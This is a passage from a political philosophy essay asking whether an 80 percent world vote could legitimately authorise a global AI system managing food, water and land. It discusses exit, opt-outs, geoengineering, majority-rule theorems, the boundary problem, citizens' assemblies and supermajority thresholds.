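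Lazar also points out that a bad ruler would be free-riding on better ones. Suppose one platform spends heavily on moderators and appeals, and a rival spends nothing. If the rival may treat its users as it likes because they could have moved to the first platform, it benefits from standards that the first one pays for. Lazar thinks this is unjust on its face, and adds that a large careless platform may make responsible governance more expensive for the others. The same applies to countries: if a few well-run ones remained outside the managing system, the system could cite them to excuse its treatment of everyone inside, while those countries bore the cost of taking people in.

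Lazar's third complaint is about the power to settle disputes among people and enforce rules on them. A ruler who tells people to "take it or leave it" is not treating them as equals, and people who can only leave have no part in deciding how they live together. One might object that a bad restaurant also relies on the good one next door, and nobody thinks that unjust, but a restaurant does not have this kind of power over its diners.

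Lazar would rather base authority partly on the chance to resist. If people could oppose a ruler without much harm to themselves and choose not to, this suggests some endorsement. Law leaves room for resistance because people can always break it. Lazar contrasts this with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online world where software makes it impossible to do anything forbidden. The managing system could work either way. If it fines farmers for drawing too much water, they can publicly refuse to pay and ask their neighbours to join them. If it controls the valves instead, it can prevent them from drawing too much, which leaves them no rule to break in protest.

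### A system with no outside

All these writers assume that there is somewhere else to go. Nozick needs many communities. Kukathas argued in 1992 that the freedom to leave a community has substance only if a wider society is open to people who leave. Okin wants women to be able to reach that wider society, and the users in Lazar's example need a second platform. Version B covers all major resources everywhere and has no opt-outs, so it fails the first condition of exit. Even if it met the others by offering free travel and full information and punishing nobody for leaving, dissenters would have nowhere to go.

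A defender may fairly reply that people cannot leave the system of states either. A person who leaves France has to live in some other state, because almost no habitable land lies outside all of them. People can now choose only which state governs them, and many cannot afford to move. But this choice still lets some people escape the worst governments, and it gives everyone else something to compare their own government with. Version B would remove that choice for everybody at once.

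### What the dissenters could take with them

Dissenters who cannot go elsewhere could perhaps stay where they are and take some of the world's resources out of the system. Locke's proviso is a natural standard for judging such an arrangement. Locke thought that a person who works unowned land may keep it, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". He gave the example of a man who takes a good drink from a river, which does no injury to another who has the whole river left.

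Philosophers disagree about what this requires once resources are scarce. Nozick read it as a rule against making others worse off than they would have been if nobody had appropriated the thing. On his reading, nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes. Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner, who defend strong individual rights, think each person is entitled to an equal share of natural resources. The managing system could satisfy Nozick's version by feeding the dissenters better than they would otherwise have eaten. But that version compares only what people receive, and the dissenters may object mainly to who decides. An equal share would at least give them control over some resources.

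For example, suppose a valley has 100 adults and 1,000 hectares of farmland, 600 along the river and 400 dry. Eighty people vote to put the land under the managing system, and twenty vote against. An equal share for the twenty is 200 hectares. If the system gave them 200 dry hectares, they would have enough land but not land as good, whereas 120 hectares by the river and 80 dry ones would meet the standard. Each group could then farm as it liked without asking the other.

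Even so, giving dissenters equal shares of land changes what they own. One who owned 50 hectares before the vote now has 10, while a labourer who owned nothing has gained 10. The proviso was a rule for taking unowned land, and most farmland today has an owner. Anyone defending an equal-share opt-out would therefore have to justify redistributing land as well as letting people leave.

Now suppose the same eighty people vote to cool the valley by one degree by putting reflective particles high in the air. The twenty dissenters cannot take a fifth of the atmosphere and keep it at the old temperature. A government can divide some uses of the atmosphere, for example by giving each person an equal right to emit carbon dioxide, but these permits would not let the dissenters choose a different temperature from their neighbours. Nothing as good is left for them, and the most anyone can offer is compensation.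 Rivers are only partly divisible, because farmers can divide the water but everyone downstream lives with the same dams and floods.

The valley was small enough to divide fairly easily, but nobody can use an equal share of the world's rivers when that share is one part in 5.9 billion. The 1.2 billion dissenters would have to pool their shares or receive credits they could spend. Credits are useful only if somebody outside the system has grain or fuel to sell, so this kind of exit works only if many people leave together.

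Self-governing territories would come closer to Nozick's framework, but how well they worked would depend on where the dissenters lived. If most of them lived in a few regions, those regions could stay out, though the yes voters there would then be overruled. But if one adult in five voted no everywhere, the dissenters would be a minority in every district and would have to move. Resettling even a tenth of them would mean moving 120 million people, and those too poor or too tied to others to go would again face the problem Okin describes. Whether the people of a territory have a right to its resources is a separate question.

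People could instead leave a single function and remain in the system for the rest, without having to move. Computing power would be relatively easy to leave, because a person with electricity could buy and run her own machines. Food would be harder, because a farm that left the food scheme would still need water and energy from the system, which could undo the exit by cutting its supply. There are also functions that a household cannot leave on its own. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson points out in *Exit and Voice* that a shared workplace or a local power grid must have a single policy, so the people involved either have a say in it or submit to whoever owns it. Version A promises "some opt-outs", but their value depends largely on whether they cover things that people can use separately.

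### Whether opt-outs would wreck the scheme

The usual objection to opt-outs is that a few people could use them to ruin an arrangement that benefits nearly everyone. A landowner on the only route for a canal might refuse permission until he is paid a fortune. People who leave might still enjoy flood defences that others maintain. Lazar rejects exit as a source of authority and also calls it a fundamental obstacle to successful governance.

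The people with the best land or water may also be the first to leave. Suppose half the farms in a scheme produce 12 tonnes of grain per hectare, half produce 8, and the scheme gives every farm the average of 10. The better farms gain by leaving, and once they leave, the average falls to 8 and the remaining farms no longer benefit from the scheme.

Setting terms for leaving can prevent most of these problems. If people leave with an equal share of average land instead of the land they owned, owners of better farms gain nothing by leaving. Those who leave can pay for the flood defences that still protect them, and a court can order the landowner to accept a canal at a fair price. None of these terms requires unwilling people to stay under the system for everything else.

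Other schemes fail unless everyone takes part. One fleet that ignores the catch limit, for example, can ruin a fishery even if every other fleet obeys it. A defender of such a scheme may be right to refuse opt-outs, but can then no longer claim that those who stay have accepted it. Freedom to leave is therefore least able to replace consent where the case for a common system is strongest.

### Solar geoengineering

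The nearest real case of a system that nobody could leave is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Kushnir (2026) writes in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that the world has not yet decided whether to use it. A United Nations Environment Programme paper of May 2026 found that solar geoengineering is not "a viable climate response", as quoted in *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a response to the paper by opponents of the technology. In November, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reported that researchers had concluded that international law weighs against using it.

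Unlike the managing system, solar geoengineering might begin without a vote. It looks cheap and simple enough for a single country to attempt, though the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) worries more about ordinary rivalry, since states and companies increasingly seem to pursue the technology for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind.

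Whether a democracy could run solar geoengineering is disputed. Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won’t mix* that decisions made for the whole planet over long periods leave little room for opting out or dissent, and they expect control to be centralised and held by experts. They also doubt that compensation could work. After a drought, nobody could prove what the weather would have been without the particles, so people could not establish that the cooling had harmed them. Dissenters under an AI system that manages resources would be better placed to prove harm, because an allocation of water leaves a record.

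Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, reply that opting out of governance decisions is not a fundamental democratic right. This seems correct in ordinary politics, since no citizen can opt out of her country's interest rates or foreign policy. They add that any target for global temperature, including those in the Paris Agreement, benefits some people more than others. One can extend the point to warming itself. Nobody can opt out of that either, so the inability to opt out of cooling cannot decide the matter alone. A defender of the managing system can use this argument for the climate, but not for farmland, which people now hold under many different arrangements.

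If people have no right to opt out, much depends on how the decision is made and whether they can reverse it. In defending democracy's ability to cope with uncertainty, Horton and colleagues cite the political scientist Adam Przeworski's view that democracies last because no party is permanently out of power and no policy is permanently ruled out. Version A roughly fits this description, but Version B does not because of its 80 percent repeal rule.

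Others have tried to preserve a role for consent. The Oxford Principles, a well-known set of geoengineering guidelines, say that researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people they affect. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, asks how such consent could be voluntary when people cannot opt out. He also considers inferring consent from people's acceptance of other technologies with similar risks. This requires an objective way to compare risks, and it gives power to the experts who compare them. Wong thinks that demands for everyone's explicit consent come from a particular ideal of participatory democracy, and that supporters of representative government might settle for institutions that people would hypothetically accept. That may well explain the disagreement, but it does not answer Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts.

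Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that refusals by the main contributors to the emissions that caused climate change can be overridden. This has some appeal, since someone who starts a fire can hardly forbid the neighbours to put it out. But the argument does not apply to some of the clearest refusals. Hassan (2025), in *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, reports that African environment ministers have reaffirmed their call for an agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and African countries have contributed very little to global emissions. Hassan also notes that civil society was largely absent from the ministers' discussions, so the ministers may not have spoken for the people of the continent.

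Smith's ideal in *Who May Geoengineer II* is a global regime, legitimate in both its procedures and its results, through which people could decide together whether and how to use geoengineering. He thinks such a regime is unlikely to develop. In the test case, something like it has already held its vote, and the people who lost can ask why a majority should decide for them when they have no way to leave.

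## What a majority vote can establish, and for whom

Defenders of majority rule offer people who lose a vote four main reasons to accept the result. Majority rule may be the only voting rule that is fair to both the voters and the options, or the one that gives each person the best chance of getting what she votes for. It may tend to find the right answer, or it may be the way to treat people as equals when they disagree. Each reason depends on conditions, and the world vote on the managing system meets some of those conditions much better than others.

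### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. The rule always gives a result, which may be a tie. It treats all voters equally, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. It also treats both options equally, so if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too. Finally, more support never hurts an option, and if the options are tied, one person's change of mind breaks the tie.

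Many familiar rules fail one of these conditions. A rule that gave landowners two votes each would not treat voters alike, and a rule that required 60 percent of the vote to change a law would favour the existing law. A rule that declared every vote a tie would treat everyone fairly but ignore their preferences.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose equal numbers of people vote for each option. If they all switched sides, each option would still have the same number of votes, so a rule that treats voters alike would have to give the same result as before. But a rule that treats the options alike would have to reverse the result, so a rule that does both must declare a tie. If one person then changes her vote, the option she moves to must win, and it must keep winning as others join her.

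The vote on the managing system appears to meet the conditions, since each adult has one vote and can only say yes or no. But Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, show that much changes with three options. In some cases, for every option there is another that a majority prefers.

Suppose voters worldwide must choose between Version A, Version B and having no system, and they divide into three equal groups. The first group prefers Version A but would take Version B over having no system. The second prefers Version B and thinks Version A is a half-measure that would be worse than having no system. The third prefers having no system but would take Version A over Version B. In votes between two options, Version B beats having no system, having no system beats Version A, and Version A beats Version B, each by two to one, so whoever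 chooses which two options go on the ballot can decide the winner.

Real opinion is often more orderly than this. Horan and colleagues prove that when one option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, choosing it is the natural extension of majority rule to more than two options. Dasgupta and Maskin also extend majority rule beyond two options, using a different set of conditions, including that no voter or coalition can gain by misreporting what they want.

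A single yes-or-no vote doesn't show whether voters prefer the proposal to other systems the organisers could have offered. All 4.7 billion yes voters might prefer Version A to Version B and still vote for Version B because the only other choice was nothing. The result would establish only that most adults prefer Version B to no system.

### The chance of getting one's way

The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule a person should want if she were joining a committee without knowing what it would vote on. He answered majority rule, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Among rules that pass a motion once it has some fixed number of votes, simple majority rule gives a typical member the smallest chance of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes. The proof assumes that the member does not know what members will want in future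 and that they vote independently.

Suppose each member of a five-person committee is equally likely to vote for or against a motion. Under majority rule, a member gets the outcome she voted for 69 percent of the time. If the motion needs four votes, the figure is 62.5 percent. If it needs all five, the figure is 53 percent, hardly better than a coin toss.

Majority rule does best because letting the larger side win a vote satisfies more people. Someone who has no idea which side she will be on should therefore want the larger side to win.

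If the model is applied to the whole world, with 5.9 billion adults each voting as if by tossing a coin, majority rule gives a person the outcome she voted for about 50.0005 percent of the time. But real voters have interests and opinions in common, so 80 percent of them can vote the same way and get what they wanted.

But the same patterns let people predict which side they will be on. A farmer in a dry district may be fairly sure she will lose any vote on moving water to better land. If three members of the committee of five always vote together against the other two, majority rule gives the three everything they vote for and the two nothing. It still satisfies more people than any other rule would, but the two have no reason to think of themselves as typical members.

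The argument also applies to many decisions, over which wins and losses may even out. Someone who votes from age 18 to 78 would vote on the system about six times in Version A, but might vote only once in Version B. Taylor's result also concerns how often people lose, not how much, so a person who loses her farm and a person who pays slightly more for bread each count as having lost one vote.

### Whether the majority is likely to be right

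A dissenter might accept losing if the result were good evidence that she was mistaken. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a reason in 1785 to think it could be. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a question with a correct answer, and each is 55 percent likely to get it right. The majority will then be right about 99.9 percent of the time. Each vote is weak evidence, like one toss of a slightly weighted coin, but a thousand tosses will nearly always show which side the coin favors.

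By the same arithmetic, if each of the 1,001 voters is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong. If they all copy one newspaper that is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is also right 55 percent of the time, so the other thousand votes add no accuracy.

In *13 theorems in search of truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld set out the assumptions of the basic theorem. Voters choose independently and are all equally likely to be right. There are exactly two options, one of which is correct or at least better, and before anyone votes, both are equally likely to be the correct one.

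A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, votes can still go wrong together because they have common causes. Voters may have learned the same way of thinking about a problem, sat in the same hot courtroom, or heard the same witness, and if that witness is lying convincingly, adding jurors doesn't help.

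Suppose that on nine questions out of ten the evidence is sound, and each voter is right 60 percent of the time. On the tenth it is misleading, and each voter is right 40 percent of the time. Each voter is then right 58 percent of the time on average. A huge electorate will still be wrong about one time in ten, whenever the evidence is misleading, although Condorcet's theorem seems to imply that with voters this accurate it will almost never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it untenable that very large groups are infallible, and defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable than smaller ones.

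The world vote is large enough to make chance errors negligible. If 5.9 billion people voted independently and each were 55 percent likely to be right, the split would be almost exactly 55 to 45. On this model, a result of 80 percent would mean that each voter was either about 80 percent likely to be right or about 80 percent likely to be wrong, and the count alone would not show which.

Common causes are hard to avoid in this vote. Everyone reads the same description of the system, and most of what they know about its behaviour probably comes from the few organisations able to build and test it. An AI system that talked to a large share of the voters would be another common cause. The test case assumes that the voters' information is accurate, but accurate information about a new machine may still be a poor guide to what it will do after thirty years.

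It is also unclear how much of the question has a correct answer. Whether fewer people would go hungry under the managing system is a matter of fact, though perhaps nobody can know it before the system starts. It is less obvious that there is a similar fact about how much control over their own land people should give up to reduce hunger. Those who think questions about values have correct answers can still apply the theorem to this part, but they need some reason to believe that the average voter is more often right than wrong about it.

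Being probably right gives a majority only the authority of an expert, such as a hydrologist. It doesn't explain why a dissenter should be obliged by the majority's decision to close her pump. That depends on how people should treat one another, which a different argument for majority rule addresses directly.

### Equality among people who disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree in good faith, both about what works and about what justice requires. They often need a common decision anyway. If they try to let the wisest person decide, they will disagree about who that is. Majority decision avoids this problem by giving each person's view the most weight it can have while all views count equally.

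Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, uses this reasoning against letting judges strike down laws. As *In Defense of Judicial Review* explains in a reply, he thinks arguments about whether courts or legislatures reach better results are inconclusive, while arguments about fair process clearly favour legislatures. He would presumably say something similar about a panel of AI experts who wanted to cancel the world vote on the grounds that they knew better.

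The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which he calls the principle of public equality. A farmer who loses half her water can't easily see this in the allocation itself, because people disagree about what allocation would be fair, but she can see that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. If she then ignores the result, she puts her own judgment above that of everybody who voted. Christiano says this is in effect "treating myself like a god or the others like children" (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *Judgments of Superiority*, 2016).

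That excerpt comes from Jason Brennan's book *Against Democracy*, which disputes the argument. Brennan thinks it depends partly on what disobedience expresses. People can think they are better informed than others without insulting them, as doctors do every day. Christiano's argument looks better if it is about power rather than opinion. A doctor may believe that she knows best, but she still may not operate on a patient who refuses. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014) defends a claim of this sort, that someone who disobeys a law made with an equal say for all fails to respect that equality.

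This is the most promising of the four arguments for the managing system. It doesn't require the majority to be right, and it applies directly to the 1.2 billion people who think the majority was wrong. But it doesn't establish that those people must obey.

One difficulty for the equality argument is that majority rule is not the only way to give people an equal say. The philosopher Ben Saunders has defended a lottery in which everybody votes and one ballot, drawn at random, decides. Every ballot would count equally, and in the test case the yes side would have an 80 percent chance of winning and the dissenters 20 percent. The equality argument was supposed to work without judging results, so its defenders cannot rely on the objection that a single draw seems a reckless way to decide the future of the world's food supply.

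The argument also holds only if people need a common decision. People who share an atmosphere do, but people in two valleys with separate rivers can farm under different rules without either group treating the other as inferior. A vote that binds both groups needs some further reason for deciding the matter together.

Waldron limits his argument to societies with democratic institutions in good working order, decent courts, a general commitment to individual rights, and good-faith disagreement about what those rights are. *In Defense of Judicial Review* cites opinion research suggesting that even Americans are ambivalent about individual rights. The world as a whole has disagreement, but it has no legislature, and many of its people live under governments that reject some of the rights in question, so the world vote is what Waldron calls a "non-core" case.

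Finally, the argument fits Version B badly because of that version's repeal rule. If the vote gets its authority from equality, it seems odd that a majority could use that authority to end most of the equality.

### Who the voters should be

Horan and colleagues start their mathematics with a fixed set of individuals. The other arguments for majority rule also take the set of voters as given, though who is included often determines the result.

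Suppose 60 people live upstream on a river, and 50 of them want a dam while 10 oppose it. Another 70 people live downstream, and 5 of them want the dam while 65 oppose it. The dam wins by 50 to 10 if only the people upstream vote, but loses by 75 to 55 if everyone does. The two groups could vote on whether to let the people downstream take part, but then someone would have to decide who takes part in that vote.

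A vote cannot settle who belongs to the electorate, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Holding an earlier vote to decide this only raises the same question again. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic procedures cannot solve it, so the electorate has to be defined some other way.

Ireland was a severe case of disagreement over whose majority should count. In the general election of 1918, Sinn Féin, which wanted independence, won 73 of the 105 Irish seats. That was a large majority in Ireland but about a tenth of the seats in the United Kingdom. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, won most of the seats in the north-east. Each side could point to a majority, and another election could not have settled which majority mattered.

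Whoever organises the world ballot has decided that the electorate is all the adults in the world, and they cannot use the result to justify that decision. Someone who denies that the world may vote on her country's rivers will not be persuaded by the fact that the world voted yes.

#### The affected and the subjected

One common reply is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle includes far more people than its supporters usually intend. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide. If they reject a proposed dam, nobody downstream loses water, but it would be absurd to say that the people there had no claim to vote. The principle should therefore include anyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Goodin thought this would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

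The managing system affects everybody by design, but people's stakes in it differ enormously. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. If so, a farmer who depends on one river should have more say over it than a city-dweller on another continent who buys a little of the farmer's grain. Their principle conflicts with May's condition that every voter counts equally. Anyone who gives people equal votes because the system affects them has to explain why the size of the effect doesn't matter.

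*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this principle to AI, arguing that every individual and community affected by AI systems has a right to shape and govern them. It proposes that people help set a system's objectives, its handling of data and the risks it may take, through such means as local councils and public audits. It does not propose a world referendum. It also warns that participation can be a token gesture when participants have no real power to decide. By this standard, a single vote for or against a finished resource-management system would let people decide once but give them very little influence over what the system is like.

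A narrower principle would include only those whom a power subjects to its commands or coercion. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has used it to argue that a state may not control its borders unilaterally, because it coerces foreigners at the border as well as its own citizens. He concludes that the group to whom a democracy owes justification is, in principle, unbounded. The managing system would enforce its allocations against everyone, so this principle also supports a worldwide vote.

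The principle that everyone subject to a power should have a vote on it applies better to running the system than to creating it, because nobody is subject to the system until it exists. If the principle also covers everyone who would be subject to a proposed power, then proposing a power is enough to create an electorate, which has some alarming consequences.

Suppose a country with 90 million adults proposes to absorb a neighbour with 10 million. All the adults in both countries vote, since they would all live under the new government. In the large country 80 million vote yes, and in the small one nobody does. The proposal has the approval of 80 percent of the adults it would govern, but most people would still call it an annexation. The small country's adults had a right to be included in any such vote, but including them did not give the large country a right to hold the vote. Likewise,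 including the dissenters in the world ballot does not show that the ballot could bind them.

#### Whether the world has a people

The political theorist David Miller thinks democracy needs more than voters with a common interest in the outcome to work well. In his view, they must also trust one another to keep to the rules, care somewhat about each other's interests, be able to discuss what to do, and expect to go on deciding together. He is sceptical of global democracy because he thinks these conditions are often met within nations but not across the world.

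India is a difficult case for this view because its nearly one billion eligible voters speak many languages and belong to several large religions, yet the losers of its elections generally accept defeat. Miller's supporters can reply that Indians share parties, courts, newspapers and a national history. The 5.9 billion adults in the test case share little of this kind, and a single ballot would not change that.

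In 2014, the philosopher Laura Valentini examined four versions of the claim that there can be no global democracy without a global people, and concluded that none of them justifies abandoning the ideal. This seems right for the long run, because trust and common discussion have often developed among people after they came to share institutions, so their absence now does not show that they could never develop. But their absence does matter for a vote held now. Version A would at least give the world's adults some practice in deciding together before the next vote, while Version B requires a permanent commitment before they have had any.

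### Counting people and counting states

A vote could count states instead of individuals, which would respect the fact that people already belong to states. The United Nations General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with well over a billion. The 97 least populous members make up a majority of the Assembly but have well under a tenth of the world's people. Authorising the managing system this way would give people in small states far more influence per person than people in large ones. Unelected governments would also cast many of the votes.

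Counting only people has the opposite fault, as the annexation example shows. With 80 percent approval overall, the result in each country depends on where the dissenters live. If one adult in five votes no in every country, every country has approved the system. But about seven in ten people live in the twenty most populous countries, which leaves fewer than 2 billion adults in all the others. The 1.2 billion dissenters could therefore be a majority in every country outside the top twenty, in which case some 170 countries would have rejected the system.

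A double majority requires a majority of people and a majority of the states or regions they live in. Switzerland changes its constitution only if most voters and most cantons agree. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of Swiss voters backed a proposal to make companies liable for harm they cause abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. The Council of the European Union passes many laws when at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote in favour. For a global AI system that manages resources, a double majority could mean a majority of the world's adults and a popular majority in most countries.

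This would stop a few very large countries from imposing the system on all the others. It would do little for scattered dissenters, such as livestock herders or members of a religion with followers in fifty countries. It also would not protect a country that voted no when most others voted yes. Only letting each country decide for itself would do that, but this might prevent any common policy on shared rivers or the atmosphere.

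Counting states also means that a vote in Iceland can do more to change the result than a vote in Indonesia, which violates May's condition that voters count alike. Defenders of double majorities can answer that people have interests as members of self-governing communities as well as individuals. But the borders of those communities mostly came from wars, treaties and colonial offices, so double majorities face the boundary problem too. A double majority is probably still the better test of worldwide agreement, because it uses the communities people already have and does not assume that they have become one.

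### A global citizens' assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, calls for a global citizens' assembly to decide on humanity's behalf how fast the most powerful AI should develop. A citizens' assembly is a small group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss it before reaching conclusions. This one would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

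Landemore and Tang think the race to build AI resembles Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a poorer but certain meal, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. Similarly, companies and countries might all prefer a slower and safer pace but keep racing because they don't trust their rivals to slow down.

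If this model is right, nobody needs to set up a world power to force the parties to hold back. Each needs assurance that the others are holding back, which Landemore and Tang think requires both verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, which helps with verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own definitions of acceptable risk are unlikely to reassure a rival company or a foreign government. An assembly that belongs to neither side might reassure them more.

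Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing people by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*. In August 2026, Landemore proposed a three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. First, AI chatbots would ask enormous numbers of people what they want from the technology and draft a statement within months. People from different countries would then discuss and revise it online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the document.

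An assembly of this kind could improve the world vote on the managing system by deciding what goes on the ballot. Its members could compare Version A, Version B and other designs before anyone reduced the choice to yes or no. They could also judge how much risk people should accept. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* describes questions of values and acceptable risk as exceptionally well suited to assemblies, unlike diagnosing an urgent technical problem. Under this division, evaluators would find out what a system can do, and the assembly would then decide what is tolerable.

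It is less clear that an assembly could authorise the system by itself. If 20 percent of the world's adults opposed the system, so would about 200 members of a random sample of 1,000, and dissenters would be represented in proportion to their numbers. But each adult would have a chance of only about one in 5.9 million of being chosen. Brennan and Freiman argue similarly in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy* that political systems based on lotteries give power to at most a small number of citizens, however closely those citizens resemble the public. An equal chance of being chosen is a form of equality, but it is not the equal say that Waldron and Christiano defend.

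A random sample would also leave dozens of small countries with no members. Reserving seats for them would again require choosing between counting people and counting states. Like the world ballot, sampling from all of humanity assumes that all of humanity is the right group to decide.

Landemore concedes that a document based on AI companies' users would have "limited legitimacy", since those users may not be representative. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. The comparison is a little too generous, because women spent generations living under laws they had no part in making. Her better defence is that the document would not be binding like a treaty. She expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts cannot enforce but governments and campaigners cite. A system that can cut off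 a farmer's water needs a much better answer to the question of whom it represents than a body that advises and embarrasses governments, for which a rough answer is enough.

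## What eighty percent adds to a bare majority

If 51 percent of the world's adults had approved the managing system, it would bind about 2.9 billion people who voted no. At 80 percent approval, it would bind 1.2 billion. The larger majority is also more secure, since one bad harvest could reduce 51 percent to 49. But a farmer who loses half her water loses the same amount whether 49 percent of voters sided with her or 1 percent did. Even 99 percent approval would leave 59 million dissenters, about the population of Italy.

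Only unanimous consent would answer the objection that nobody may impose the system on people who have not consented. People who want to overrule as few others as possible will value every extra percentage point of approval, but 80 percent is not a special threshold for them either. Several writers have nonetheless tried to work out how large a majority a decision needs.

### Rousseau and Wicksell

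Rousseau gives two rules in *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). The graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity. The more urgent the question, the smaller the margin may be, and a majority of one is enough when people must decide at once. Handing control of the world's food and water to an AI system is about as grave as a question can be, so under the first rule it would need far more than 51 percent. A worldwide harvest failure would justify a smaller margin, but only for emergency measures.

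These rules rest on Rousseau's idea of the general will, which is roughly what citizens want as members of one community. He thought that people who vote on a law are judging whether it fits the general will, so those who lose learn that they were mistaken. But like Locke, he applies this only to people who have already joined the community. Those who refuse the founding agreement stay outside it as "foreigners among citizens". If the managing system creates a new worldwide community, 80 percent approval is not enough by Rousseau's standard.

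He also knew that a vote can be too close to unanimous. Under the Roman emperors, he says, fear and flattery turned votes into acclamation. When the emperor Otho was fighting Vitellius for the throne, the senators made a deafening noise while they cursed Vitellius, so that if he won he would not know what each of them had said. The secret ballot in the test case removes this worry, but in a real election 99 percent approval may be worse evidence than 80 percent.

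The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for near-unanimity on taxes in an 1896 essay, published in English in 1958 as *A New Principle of Just Taxation*. He called it "a blatant injustice" to make someone pay for an activity that does nothing for him or even harms him. DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes the passage and notes that Wicksell was on the left. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, he imagined a parliament that resembled the population and could act only unanimously, then relaxed the requirement to three-quarters or seven-eighths. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, reads him as holding that nobody may presume a tax to be legitimate, because its legitimacy must come from rules that free people could accept.

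Wicksell's rule would block bad taxes and also encourage people to propose better ones. Suppose a canal costs 60 coins and is worth 40 coins to each of two farmers, but nothing to their eight neighbours. If all ten would pay 6 coins each, the neighbours vote no and the canal fails, although it is worth more than it costs. If the two farmers pay 30 each, they still gain and nobody else loses. A rule that requires near-unanimity gives the farmers a reason to propose the second arrangement.

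That benefit comes from setting a large-majority requirement before the vote, and in the test case we know only that a large majority voted yes. If the organisers needed just 51 percent, they had no reason to compensate farmers in dry districts, and the extra 29 points may have come from people who stood to gain at those farmers' expense. If they had needed 95 percent, they would have had to improve the offer. But a rule like Wicksell's also lets people who benefit from an unfair distribution refuse to change it. He recognised this problem and wrote that justice in taxation presupposes justice in the existing distribution of property.

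### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed Wicksell's idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. Raising the required majority reduces the harm she can expect from decisions that others make against her interests. This harm reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. But raising the required majority also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement, very steeply near unanimity, when each remaining voter can demand large concessions in return for a yes. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort.

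As an illustration with invented numbers, let *k* be the share of votes a proposal needs. Suppose the expected harm from bad decisions is 20(1−*k*)² and the effort of reaching agreement, measured in the same units, is 10*k*². Their sum is lowest when 40(1−*k*) = 20*k*, which gives a threshold of 67 percent. If decisions can do five times as much harm, the expected harm becomes 100(1−*k*)² and the best threshold rises to 91 percent.

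| Share of votes required | Total cost, ordinary stakes | Total cost, stakes five times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| 67% | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| 91% | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With these formulas, 80 percent is the best threshold only if the stakes are exactly twice the ordinary ones. The last row makes unanimity look better than it is, since bargaining with every one of 5.9 billion people would never end. But the general pattern supports Rousseau's first rule. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that can take away their property.

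Even with the best threshold, deciding together may be worse than not doing so. If each person loses 8 on the same scale when resources stay under existing arrangements, collective control is better at ordinary stakes, where each person loses 6.7, but worse at the higher ones, where each loses at least 9.1. So even if 80 percent is a suitable majority for running the world's resources, it doesn't follow that one system should run them.

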